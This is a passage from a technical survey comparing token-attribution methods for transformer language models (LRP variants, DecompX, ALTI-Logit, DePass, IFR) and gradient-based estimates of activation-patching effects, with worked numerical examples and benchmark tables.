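| Length of the contribution vector | 0.5 | 1.75 | – |
| Contribution vector · u (forward) | 2.0 | 0.875 | 2.875 |
| Gradient in the frozen network | (1, 0.125) | (7, 0.875) | – |
| Gradient · embedding (backward) | 2.0 | 0.875 | 2.875 |

The two methods agree on each token's share of the logit, but ranking the tokens by vector length reverses their order. Token 2's vector is 3.5 times as long as token 1's, yet token 1 supplies 70% of the logit because u weights the first coordinate eight times as heavily as the second. Both rankings are correct, since length measures how much a token contributes to h, while its share measures how much of that contribution reaches this logit.

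### What has to match

The shares are equal if the two methods meet four conditions:

1. They hold the same attention weights and normalization scales constant, and treat the mean subtraction in LayerNorm the same way.
2. They use the same slope for each activation function and split gated products the same way.
3. They keep the biases' share separate from the tokens, and they agree on whether a position vector counts as part of its token.
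4. The forward method carries whole vectors through every layer and reads them out with a dot product, not a length.

CP-LRP with the identity rule and DecompX without its biases meet all four, as long as DecompX still computes its gates from the full hidden vectors.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses a different slope. It replaces each activation function with its tangent at the neuron's input and adds the tangent's intercept to a running bias vector. Suppose a GELU neuron without a bias receives 1 from a single token, so its output is 0.841. The tangent has a slope of 1.083, so the token gets 1.083 and the bias vector gets −0.242. DecompX gives the token 0.841.

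This decomposition has its own backward equivalent, the original implementation by Ali and colleagues, which sent ordinary gradients through the activation functions and so used tangents. Oh and Schuler call their decomposition exact, but the total is exact only because the bias vector absorbs the intercepts. Their first experiment used the language model OPT, whose activation function is ReLU, and the tangent and the ratio give the same shares for ReLU.

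Gated MLPs offer another choice. Golden holds the whole first branch constant, including its SiLU. If that branch depends only on token 1 and the second branch only on token 2, token 2 gets the entire product. The half rule would give each token half. It also has a forward version, in which token k's part of a product ab is

½ (a_k b + a b_k)

where a_k and b_k are the token's parts of the two branches. Both choices reproduce the output exactly, so a perfect reconstruction does not show that the token shares are the only reasonable ones.

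The forward and backward methods can give different numbers when they treat biases differently. Adding a bias of (0, 1) to the output in the two-token example raises the logit to 3.375. The backward pass leaves the tokens' shares at 2.0 and 0.875 and assigns 0.5 to the bias. DecompX's AbsDot option gives the whole bias to token 2, because only token 2's vector has a component along it, so token 2's share rises to 1.375. An ordinary backward pass cannot reproduce this, since AbsDot divides each bias using contribution vectors that the backward pass never computes.

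### Comparisons between the two families

Two papers come close to showing the equivalence. Arras and colleagues prove the backward half and point out that ALTI-Logit linearizes attention and normalization in the same way as LRP. Golden arrives at the sum over tokens from work on image-denoising networks. The remaining step is to identify the terms of that sum with both the contribution vectors and the relevances.

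Without that step, readers can easily misread experiments that compare "vector-based" methods with "gradient-based" ones. In the masking test by Modarressi and colleagues, gradient×input scored 0.310 on SST-2, about half of DecompX's 0.627. But they used the ordinary gradient and scored each token by a vector length, which discards the sign. Gradient×input on the frozen network would give the same shares as DecompX without biases, and leaving out the biases hardly changed DecompX's results. The gap therefore comes from the treatment of the gates and the readout, not from working forward instead of backward.

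The same caution applies to Oh and Schuler's finding that their importance measure correlated only weakly with gradient norms, even when they multiplied the gradients by the inputs. They concluded that the measure captures something different. It does differ from those norms, but the logit shares it is based on are gradient×input, computed with constant attention weights and normalization scales.

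### Where the families part

Reading out a length discards sign and direction, as the two-token example shows. *LIG* (2026) keeps the length but restores the sign. It applies integrated gradients to the length of an output vector, so the token scores sum to the change in length from a baseline, and it treats this sum as the counterpart of conservation. With constant attention weights and a baseline of zero, each token's score would be the dot product of its contribution vector with h/‖h‖. In the example, the scores would be 0.14 and 1.68, which sum to the length of h, 1.82. This is the same readout as for a logit, with h's own direction in place of u. (*LIG* itself sends the interpolated inputs through the whole attention computation, so its scores would differ.)

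Rollout reduces each vector to one number between layers, so it loses the vector's direction. ALTI-Logit agrees with CP-LRP in the two-token example because that example has no earlier layer to roll out and no MLP. In a deeper model, CP-LRP also traces the MLPs' relevance back to the tokens, while ALTI-Logit leaves it assigned to the MLPs.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, carry vectors through every layer and read them out on a logit, but they split each MLP neuron differently. They take the amounts a_m that the components contribute to the neuron's input and divide its output according to a softmax over them:

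share of component m = exp(a_m) / Σ_m′ exp(a_m′)

Suppose a GELU neuron receives 3 from one token and −1 from another, so its output is 1.95. Splitting that output by ratio gives the tokens 2.93 and −0.98, while splitting it by softmax gives them 1.92 and 0.04. The softmax therefore assigns a small positive share to the token with the negative contribution. A token that contributed 0 would also get a positive share, because exp(0) is 1.

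The softmax also makes the scores depend on how one groups the tokens. In the frozen network, a word's share is always the sum of its tokens' shares. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, which sum to 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 when the method treats it as one component. The total over the prompt stays at about 26.2, so the difference moves to other words. No single backward pass can produce such scores, because each component effectively has its own gate.

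Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax is a heuristic and keep it because it did better in their tests. On Llama-2-7B, masking the top tenth of tokens as ranked with the softmax changed the correct answer's probability by 80.8% on average, compared with 59.4% for a linear split. This is evidence that the softmax finds tokens the model relies on, but not that it divides the logit more accurately.

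AttnLRP differs from the norm-based methods because it assigns relevance to queries and keys, not because it runs backward. One could also compute it forward. In the head with tokens 1 and −1 and a query of 1, token 1 supplies its value and, as a key, half of its score. Half of its value's contribution is 0.440. Its half of the score, passed through the slope of the softmax, changes the weights and adds 0.105 to the output, and half of that is 0.052. The sum is 0.493, the same as in the backward calculation. These forward parts would not add up to the head's output, since the softmax absorbs some of it.

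Norm-based methods have no counterpart to the gamma rule either, but one can construct it. The neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2 has a value of 4. With γ = 0.25, the gamma rule is equivalent to the basic rule with weights of 2.73 and −1.45, which also give 4 for this input. A forward method could apply these altered weights to its contribution vectors. The resulting parts would still sum to the true hidden vector, apart from biases, but they would no longer show how the model's own weights transformed each token's contribution. Arras and colleagues construct such a modified layer for the limit of large γ, but they run it backward.

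A backward rule has a forward counterpart whenever its scores are linear in u. One way to test for linearity is to compute the scores for word A's logit, for word B's logit and for the difference between the two logits. If the scores for the difference do not equal A's scores minus B's, no set of contribution vectors can produce the rule's scores. The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf fails this test because it keeps only the positive part of each product of relevance and gradient.

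The table compares the assumptions. All the methods in it hold the normalization scale constant.

| Method | Attention weights | MLP activation | Carried between layers | Readout | Same token shares as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP with the identity rule | Constant | Ratio | Gradient | One logit | DecompX without biases |
| DecompX without biases | Constant | Ratio | Vectors | Any class | CP-LRP with the identity rule |
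| Ali and colleagues, original version | Constant | Tangent | Gradient | One logit | Oh and Schuler |
| Oh and Schuler | Constant | Tangent | Vectors | Any word | Ali and colleagues, original version |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, with MLP | Constant | Ratio | Nothing (one layer) | Length | – |
| GlobEnc | Constant | Omitted | One number per token pair | Length | – |
| ALTI | Constant | Omitted | One number per token pair | Distance to the output | – |
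| ALTI-Logit | Constant | Not traced to tokens | One number per token pair | One logit | – |
| DePass | Constant | Softmax split | Vectors | Any direction | – |
| AttnLRP | Receive half the relevance | Ratio | Gradient | One logit | – |

### One logit or many directions

When the two methods give the same numbers, the choice between them depends on what one wants to vary. A forward decomposition fixes the sources, usually the tokens, and lets one choose the output afterward. In the two-token example, a second output word with the vector (−1, 2) has a logit of 3.0, which the same contribution vectors split into shares of −0.5 and 3.5.

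This matters for quantities that depend on the whole vocabulary. Oh and Schuler subtract a token's contribution from all the logits, apply the softmax again and measure how much the log probability of the next word falls. A contribution that raises every logit equally therefore scores zero, but one cannot tell this from the relevances for a single logit.

The direction can also come from a classifier instead of a word. Hong and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect false information in hidden states, then used contribution vectors to find the prompt tokens responsible. On questions from the CounterFact dataset, a false statement in the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens their method identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for masking tokens whose own hidden states looked false. Their method did better in ten of twelve combinations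 of model and dataset.

They also read the vectors out on the features of a sparse autoencoder. In a passage about city planning, a feature for climate change had an activation of 7.47 at the word "environmental". The word "climate", 21 positions earlier, contributed 9.44 to that activation, while "environmental" itself contributed −0.66. A backward pass can also start from a feature or a classifier, so the forward method is mainly useful when there are many such outputs or when one does not know in advance which will matter.

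The matrices M_k also describe how the frozen network would treat any vector in token k's place. Golden decomposed them into their strongest input and output directions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama-3.2-3B continues with "most", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix, and the strongest output directions often decoded to "most" and "one". But the matrices are exact only for the prompt that produced them. Computing them for this model also takes 3,072 backward passes, because each pass yields only one row of each token's matrix.

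A backward pass requires choosing an output but not the sources, so a single pass scores tokens, heads and neurons. DePass has to start a separate decomposition at each layer to score that layer's components, with one vector for each component and one for the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, that means 33 vectors per position for the heads of one layer and 11,009 for its MLP neurons.

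## Do the two families pick the same tokens?

With matching settings, CP-LRP and DecompX rank the tokens identically, but ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP divide the logit differently. Nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with LRP until 2025, when Arras and colleagues tested both on the same sentences.

### Finding the subject of a verb

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject. After "The keys to the old cabinet", the next word should be "are" because of "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Arras and colleagues started from an existing collection of similar Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four nouns between the subject and the verb, all opposite in number to the subject. They found each verb's subject with a parser, a program that labels grammatical relations. After filtering, 28,602 sentences remained for GPT-2 and 28,629 for Llama 3. The models received only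 the text before the verb, which had a median length of eight or nine tokens.

The methods explained the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. The results cover only the sentences in which the model chose the correct form, which were 92% to 96% of the total.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the subject ranks when a method sorts a sentence's tokens from most to least relevant. Each sentence's score is 1 divided by the subject's position. If the subject has several tokens, the highest-ranked one counts. The MRR is the average score over all sentences. For example, if the subject is in positions 1, 2 and 4 in three sentences, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58.

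| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient×input | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

All three decomposition methods do much better than gradient×input, which is no better than chance on GPT-2 small. ALTI-Logit ranks first and AttnLRP last on both GPT-2 models, but AttnLRP ranks first on both Llama models. ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP also swap places between the two Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much even though most components of these architectures are similar.

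On BERT-base, AttnLRP scored 0.705 and CP-LRP scored 0.637, with higher scores being better. ALTI-Logit couldn't be used there without a substantial redesign, because BERT-base normalizes after each part of a block. The size of the plain gradient scored 0.718 on BERT-base, slightly better than either LRP method, but only 0.311 on Llama-3.2-3B, which is worse than a random order. A good result on one model family is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

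ALTI-Logit's lead on GPT-2 also depends on the measure. It ranks the subject nearer the top than CP-LRP does, but it does not give the subject a larger share of the total positive relevance. On GPT-2 small, the subject's share was 36.7% under CP-LRP and 34.2% under ALTI-Logit. On GPT-2 XL, the two shares were almost equal.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP both hold the attention weights and normalization scales constant, so their difference on GPT-2 must come mostly from the rollout or the MLPs. ALTI-Logit evidently found the subject even though its token scores leave out the MLPs, and leaving them out may even have helped. Running CP-LRP with the gradient blocked at every MLP would separate the two causes.

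On GPT-2 and BERT, which have no gated MLPs, CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ only in the attention layers. Sending relevance through the softmax lowered the MRR on GPT-2 and raised it on BERT, so this step does not reliably help or hurt. On Llama, the two methods also treat the gated MLPs differently, and this difference accounted for about half of AttnLRP's lead in the ablation on Llama 2. It could also explain part of the jump from 0.533 to 0.814 on Llama-3.2-1B.

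Another candidate is the start token, which Llama places before every prompt. Arras and colleagues looked at heatmaps for the five sentences with the largest logit differences on Llama-3.2-1B. AttnLRP concentrated relevance on the subject, while ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both the subject and the start token. If the start token outranks the subject, the reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5, even if the method ordered all the real words correctly.

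The published averages imply that another token often ranks first instead of the subject. Under CP-LRP on Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among the two most relevant tokens in 69% of sentences. If it had ranked first in all of those, the MRR would have been at least 0.69 instead of 0.533. Together, these two numbers imply that the subject ranked first in 17% to 38% of sentences. The same calculation gives 35% to 56% for ALTI-Logit and 67% to 74% for AttnLRP. We can't tell from the averages which token ranked first instead. Ranking the tokens again without the start token would show how much of the reversal the start token causes.

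There is a good argument for leaving out the start token. In Llama, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the start token's vectors are the same for every prompt, and only the attention they receive varies. Relevance that reaches the start token through its value vectors therefore resembles the relevance assigned to a bias term more than evidence from the sentence.

### Whether the subject is the right answer

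Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on similar sentences in 2023, but they took the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "When the dog barks, the cats near the gate", they would count "dog" as correct, although the next verb has to agree with "cats". They reported an MRR of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. With corrected subjects, Arras and colleagues found 0.81. This 0.21 difference is larger than the 0.17 gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on that model, so labeling errors with an effect this large could easily hide a real difference between methods.

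Even a correct label describes the sentence's grammar, which may not be what the model used. In "These keys to the old cabinet", "These" also signals a plural. A method that ranks "These" first and "keys" second might describe the model accurately but would have a reciprocal rank of 0.5.

Still, the distracting nouns make it hard for a model to choose the right verb without using the subject. A model that followed the nearest noun would often choose wrong, and these models chose correctly at least 92% of the time. So the subject almost certainly matters in most sentences, though other words may matter too. One could test this for a single sentence by changing "keys" to "key" and checking whether the model's preferred verb changes.

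Another of the benchmark's measures uses a strict ground truth, which can mislead. It requires positive relevance for the subject and zero or negative relevance for every other token. Random scores reach 0.50, while the three decomposition methods scored between 0.23 and 0.45. Arras and colleagues conclude that the requirement is wrong, which seems right because other words can also support the correct verb.

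### Masking tests of norm-based methods

Tests that remove tokens need no ground truth. Modarressi and colleagues used a masking test on BERT to compare DecompX with two older norm-based methods and two gradient methods. The table gives the drop in the predicted class's probability, averaged over several masking levels. Besides SST-2, the datasets cover inference between sentences (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

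| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The older norm-based methods have no consistent advantage over gradients. GlobEnc trails both gradient methods on all four datasets, ALTI beats them on two and loses on two, and DecompX leads on all four. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of tokens in each movie review, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.89% by 2.64 points with DecompX, 7.34 points with the next best norm-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

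*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) repeated the masking test on three of the tasks. Pilehvar also co-wrote DecompX, so the check was not fully independent. DecompX again scored well ahead of integrated gradients, with 0.574 against 0.367 on SST-2, 0.585 against 0.466 on MNLI, and 0.460 against 0.364 on QNLI.

DecompX did worse on a fourth task, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers masked the top tokens and measured how well the model's ratings still correlated with human ratings, so a lower correlation is better. DecompX scored 0.336, gradient×input 0.358 and a random order 0.457. Ranking tokens by the length of their input embeddings, which ignores everything the model does with them, scored 0.321.

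Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a classifier, which led them to measure the lengths of DecompX's final vectors. But a rating model also has a final layer that turns a vector into a number. Their method uses that layer, and they could have passed DecompX's vectors through it too. So the result is better evidence against using vector lengths than against the decomposition.

Neither study included LRP. CP-LRP with the identity rule is equivalent to DecompX, so it should score about as well as DecompX on the classification tests, but we can't infer the same for AttnLRP.

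Other evaluations have the same gap. Arras and colleagues report that earlier tests of ALTI and ALTI-Logit included erasure of single tokens, three gradient methods, attention rollout and GlobEnc, but not LRP. GlobEnc's evaluation used gradient×input as the reference standard rather than as a competing method.

Two papers from 2026 still test the families separately. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests DePass and a relative of ALTI on Llama-3.1-8B but lists no LRP method among its baselines. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP on 60 errors by language models and leaves out norm-based methods. Changing the model's wrong prediction required masking an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP.

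### Both families on the same model

Two studies from 2026 run both families on the same model. Their norm-based method is Information Flow Routes (IFR), which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024. IFR uses ALTI's distance to measure how much each part contributed to a vector, and traces these contributions back through the network. Its scores are never negative and do not depend on the output word being explained.

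*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compared IFR with AttnLRP and CP-LRP on GPT-2 small, using 300 sentences from a large text collection. It used the zeroing test of Achtibat and colleagues, but recorded the probability of the model's original next word instead of its logit. A larger area between the two curves is better.

| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
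|---|---|---|
| IFR | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP here, but CP-LRP found verbs' subjects more reliably on this same model. Which of the two does better therefore depends on the test as well as the model. On GPT-2 small, a norm-based method did best in both tests, though not the same one each time.

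The LRP scores in the table explain the logit relative to the vocabulary average, as LXT's tutorial advises for GPT-2. The raw logit is around −100. When Chen and colleagues explained it instead, the relevances had a negative sum in 99.5% of examples, and AttnLRP passed the test on only 6% of them. IFR does not use the logit, so its scores are the same either way.

The choice of sentences also matters. The researchers kept only sentences where the model's top prediction was a content word with a probability of at least 10%. Without this filter, two thirds of the predictions were line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the context is destroyed.

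In the second study, AttnLRP scored higher than IFR in 10 of 12 comparisons. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested both methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They measured how relevant each input token was to the whole written response, including its intermediate reasoning. Then they removed all the tokens, restored the most relevant ones first, and recorded how likely the original response became. They ran this test twice on each of six benchmarks, once with image patches alone and once with image and text tokens together.

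The margins are small. With image and text together, AttnLRP averages 0.549 over the six benchmarks and IFR averages 0.536. Attention rollout, which ignores what the tokens contain, almost matches IFR at 0.533, so this test does not separate the methods well.

### What removing tokens measures

IFR's success on GPT-2 is surprising because it ranks the tokens identically whichever output word one asks about, yet it had the largest area of the three when the measure was the predicted word's probability. Evidently, a method can do well on this test by finding tokens that matter to the model in general. It doesn't have to identify which tokens favored one word over another, as it does in the subject–verb benchmark.

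Removing tokens also creates inputs of a kind the model may never have been trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a set of interventions and the model was trained on inputs altered by those interventions. GPT-2 was not trained with zeroed embeddings, so the test by Chen and colleagues does not meet the second condition.

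BERT's pretraining included mask tokens, which is why Modarressi and colleagues masked tokens instead of deleting them. But pretraining masked only about 15% of the tokens, and many of the test inputs have far more masked. The probability can therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar as well as because evidence is missing. On MNLI, Abbasi and colleagues found that masking tokens in random order lowered the probability by 0.361 on average, more than half of the 0.585 drop for DecompX. The difference between a method's score and the random-order score is therefore more informative than the method's raw score.

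Removing a token also changes where the model attends. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a test that avoids this by perturbing the tokens while keeping the original attention weights. Changes in the output then come mainly from the tokens' content.

Testing with fixed attention weights is fairer to CP-LRP and the norm-based methods, which treat those weights as constant. The ordinary test also counts a token's influence on where the model attends. If a method did well with fixed weights but badly on the ordinary test, its errors would probably come from ignoring that influence.

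### Similar accuracy without agreement

No published study appears to report rank correlations between LRP scores and norm-based scores, and the accuracy figures don't measure how closely the two rankings agree. Two methods that each rank the subject first in 70% of sentences might do so in the same sentences, or they might overlap in as few as 40% of all sentences. Even where both rank the subject first, they can order the other tokens differently.

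Other attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, although many people treat these methods as interchangeable. It adds that a disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same quantity. IFR and AttnLRP don't meet that condition, because only AttnLRP explains a particular output.

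Another experiment by Chen and colleagues on GPT-2 small comes closest to a direct comparison of scores. The model has to complete prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier work found that it does this partly by detecting that "Bob" occurs twice and suppressing that name. The control prompts replace the second "Bob" with a third name. The table gives the relevance of the name in that position as a percentage of the prompt's total positive relevance.

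| Method | Control name, explaining that name | Control name, explaining another name | Repeated name, explaining that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7.2% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| AttnLRP | 54.5% | −4.3% | 2.1% |
| CP-LRP | 73.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% |

All three methods did far better than chance in the removal test on this model, yet they give the control name 7%, 55% and 74% of the positive relevance when the model predicts that name. IFR gives the control name the same score when the model predicts a different name, while both LRP methods give clearly different scores in the two cases.

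AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ most on the repeated name. Under AttnLRP, the name loses nearly all the relevance it would get from being copied, while under CP-LRP it keeps about a third. This fits the known mechanism, which suppresses the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy names. CP-LRP holds the resulting attention weights constant, so it cannot attribute that change to the second "Bob". Chen and colleagues caution that there is no ground truth for how much relevance should remain.

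## Predicting the effect of interventions on internal components

The backward pass that scores tokens also scores attention heads, MLPs and single neurons. Researchers usually want to know how the output would change if one of these internal components had a different value. A relevance score does not directly measure this, because it is the component's share of the output the model actually produced.

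### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching tests an intervention's effect by running the model on two prompts, replacing a single activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measuring the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for it.

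Take the earlier prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Swapping the two names throughout gives a second prompt, which should continue with "Bob". Let L be the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob". If L is 3 on the first prompt and falls to 1 when one head's output comes from the second, that head's effect is −2. For a component n and prompts x and x′,

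c(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

Testing an intervention on each component requires a separate forward pass. Testing them all is slow in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads in total and about 14,000 MLP neurons in each layer.

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed as a faster substitute, estimates every effect from one gradient:

ĉ(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

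The gradient comes from the first prompt. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

Relevance patching, the method in *RelP*, keeps the activation difference and changes only the gradient:

ĉ(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ(n)

Here ρ(n) is the factor that LRP multiplies by an activation to get its relevance. When the rules are in their detached form, ρ(n) is the gradient of L with the network's gates held constant, so the amount of computation stays the same. If n(x′) were zero, the estimate would be the negative of the component's relevance.

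### Results on eight models

*RelP* tested both estimates on 100 prompt pairs like the one above, using models from four families. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each estimate and the true patching effects, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
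| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

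RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its largest gain is on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. On attention outputs, attribution patching already does well in most models. RelP's gain is below 0.04 in six of the eight models, and it does slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Both methods do poorly on Qwen2-7B.

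One large error can bring a Pearson correlation close to zero, so attribution patching may still be accurate for most MLPs. The first MLP is a likely source of such an error. In GPT-2 Small it works almost as an extension of the token embedding, and Nanda had already found linear estimates unreliable there. *RelP*'s plots for GPT-2 Small and Large also show attribution patching to be inaccurate at this layer. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1.

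The accuracy of attribution patching varies just as much in models that control robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two such models. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two methods was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for directional changes to the instruction, but real patching gave a negative effect. Anyone using attribution patching on a new model would therefore have to check its estimates against some real patches.

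### Why a wrong gradient can predict better

A gradient that ignores changes in the gates predicts the effect of patching better than the ordinary gradient does. This is surprising, because the ordinary gradient is the correct slope at the first prompt and real patching lets every gate change. *RelP* cites noisy gradients in deep networks as the reason attribution patching is weak. Another possible explanation is the size of the patch, since a gradient is accurate for small changes and a patch can replace a whole vector.

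Suppose a norm divides a vector by its length, and the output is the first coordinate of the result. Patching (4, 3) to (−4, 3) changes the output from 0.8 to −0.8, a drop of 1.6. Both vectors have length 5, so holding the divisor constant gives the exact change, −8/5 = −1.6. The ordinary gradient with respect to the first coordinate is 0.072, so it predicts a change of −8 × 0.072 = −0.576, about a third of the true drop. The gradient is wrong here because it accounts for the divisor shrinking at the start of the patch, but not for its return to 5 by the end.

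Patches to the residual stream probably resemble this example, because two prompts that differ only in their names should produce vectors of similar length at the same position. A patch that mainly changes the length gives the opposite result. For example, changing (4, 3) to (4.4, 3.3) leaves the normalized vector unchanged. The gradient correctly predicts no effect, but the constant divisor predicts a rise of 0.08.

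Activation functions follow the same pattern. The table shows how a GELU neuron's output changes when a patch changes its input.

| Change in input | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1.1 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.084 |
| 1 → 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| 1 → −1 | −1.000 | −2.166 | −1.683 |
| −1 → 1 | 1.000 | −0.167 | 0.317 |

The gradient is more accurate for the small change. The constant ratio is exact when the patch sets the input to zero, and more accurate than the gradient for the two large changes, though its error is still large when the patch switches the neuron on.

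For gated products, the half rule is exact if the patch sets both branches to zero. With branches of 2 and 3, the product falls by 6. The half rule predicts this fall, while the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 12. But if the patch only lowers the first branch from 2 to 1, the product falls by 3, as the gradient predicts, while the half rule predicts a fall of 1.5. Constant gates therefore suit large patches that leave the gates nearly unchanged or that take a signal close to zero, but they are not generally better for predicting interventions.

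It is unclear which rule helps most in practice. *RelP* always used the constant normalization scale together with the identity rule for activations, so its results don't show how much each contributes. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate on the residual stream, which suggests that normalization is not the only source of error.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) takes a different approach, keeping the true gradient and adding a correction for curvature. If a patch changes an activation a by δ, the change in the output score M is

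M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The paper identifies the second as the main part of the error and computes it with one Hessian-vector product, which gives the effect of H in the direction of the patch without building the whole matrix. Constant gates replace the slope instead, and need no second derivatives.

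### Components that redirect attention

Constant attention weights should fail when a component acts by changing where a later head reads. In the scalar head with tokens 1 and −1, changing the query reverses the output:

| Patch to the query | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Attention weights constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → −1 | −1.52 | −0.84 | 0 |
| 5 → −5 | −2.00 | −0.002 | 0 |

If the attention weights are held constant, the estimate is always zero. The ordinary gradient estimates about half the effect in the first case and almost none of it in the second, where the head has nearly all its attention on one token.

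*RelP* lists the AH-rule among its rules for transformers, but its experiments on the eight models did not use it. They held the normalization scales and activation ratios constant, applied the half rule in Qwen2 and Gemma2, and used the ordinary gradient for the attention weights. The correlation of 0.956 is therefore not evidence for treating attention weights as constant. Omitting the rule suits the task of identifying the indirect object, because GPT-2 does this partly by changing the queries of the heads that copy names.

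To measure how much a patch's effect depends on changes in later attention patterns, one can repeat the patch with those patterns frozen. If part of the effect disappears, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) classifies that part as acting through attention weights.

An estimate that holds attention weights constant can miss much of the effect of intervening on a learned direction. Distributed alignment search learns which part of a vector to replace to best produce the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that replacing these parts inside the network often had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector, mostly through attention.

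Patching one part of a vector can have a larger effect than patching the whole vector when the rest has the opposite effect. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, exactly in a frozen network and to first order in the real one. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction of the final vector moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire vector. A large patching effect, real or estimated, is therefore weak evidence that a component carries the information on its own.

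### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have the same limitation, in exchange for additive links. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The nodes are active features, token embeddings, output logits and reconstruction errors, and each link measures how much one node directly contributes to another.

The features come from transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A link can therefore bypass the MLP's activation function, whereas LRP would hold that function's ratio of output to input constant. The graphs treat the other nonlinearities as LRP does, by freezing the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. For one prompt, the direct links between features are then linear, and a feature's activity is the sum of its incoming links, up to its activation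 threshold. Replacing the MLPs introduces the reconstruction errors, because transcoders only approximate the MLPs' outputs.

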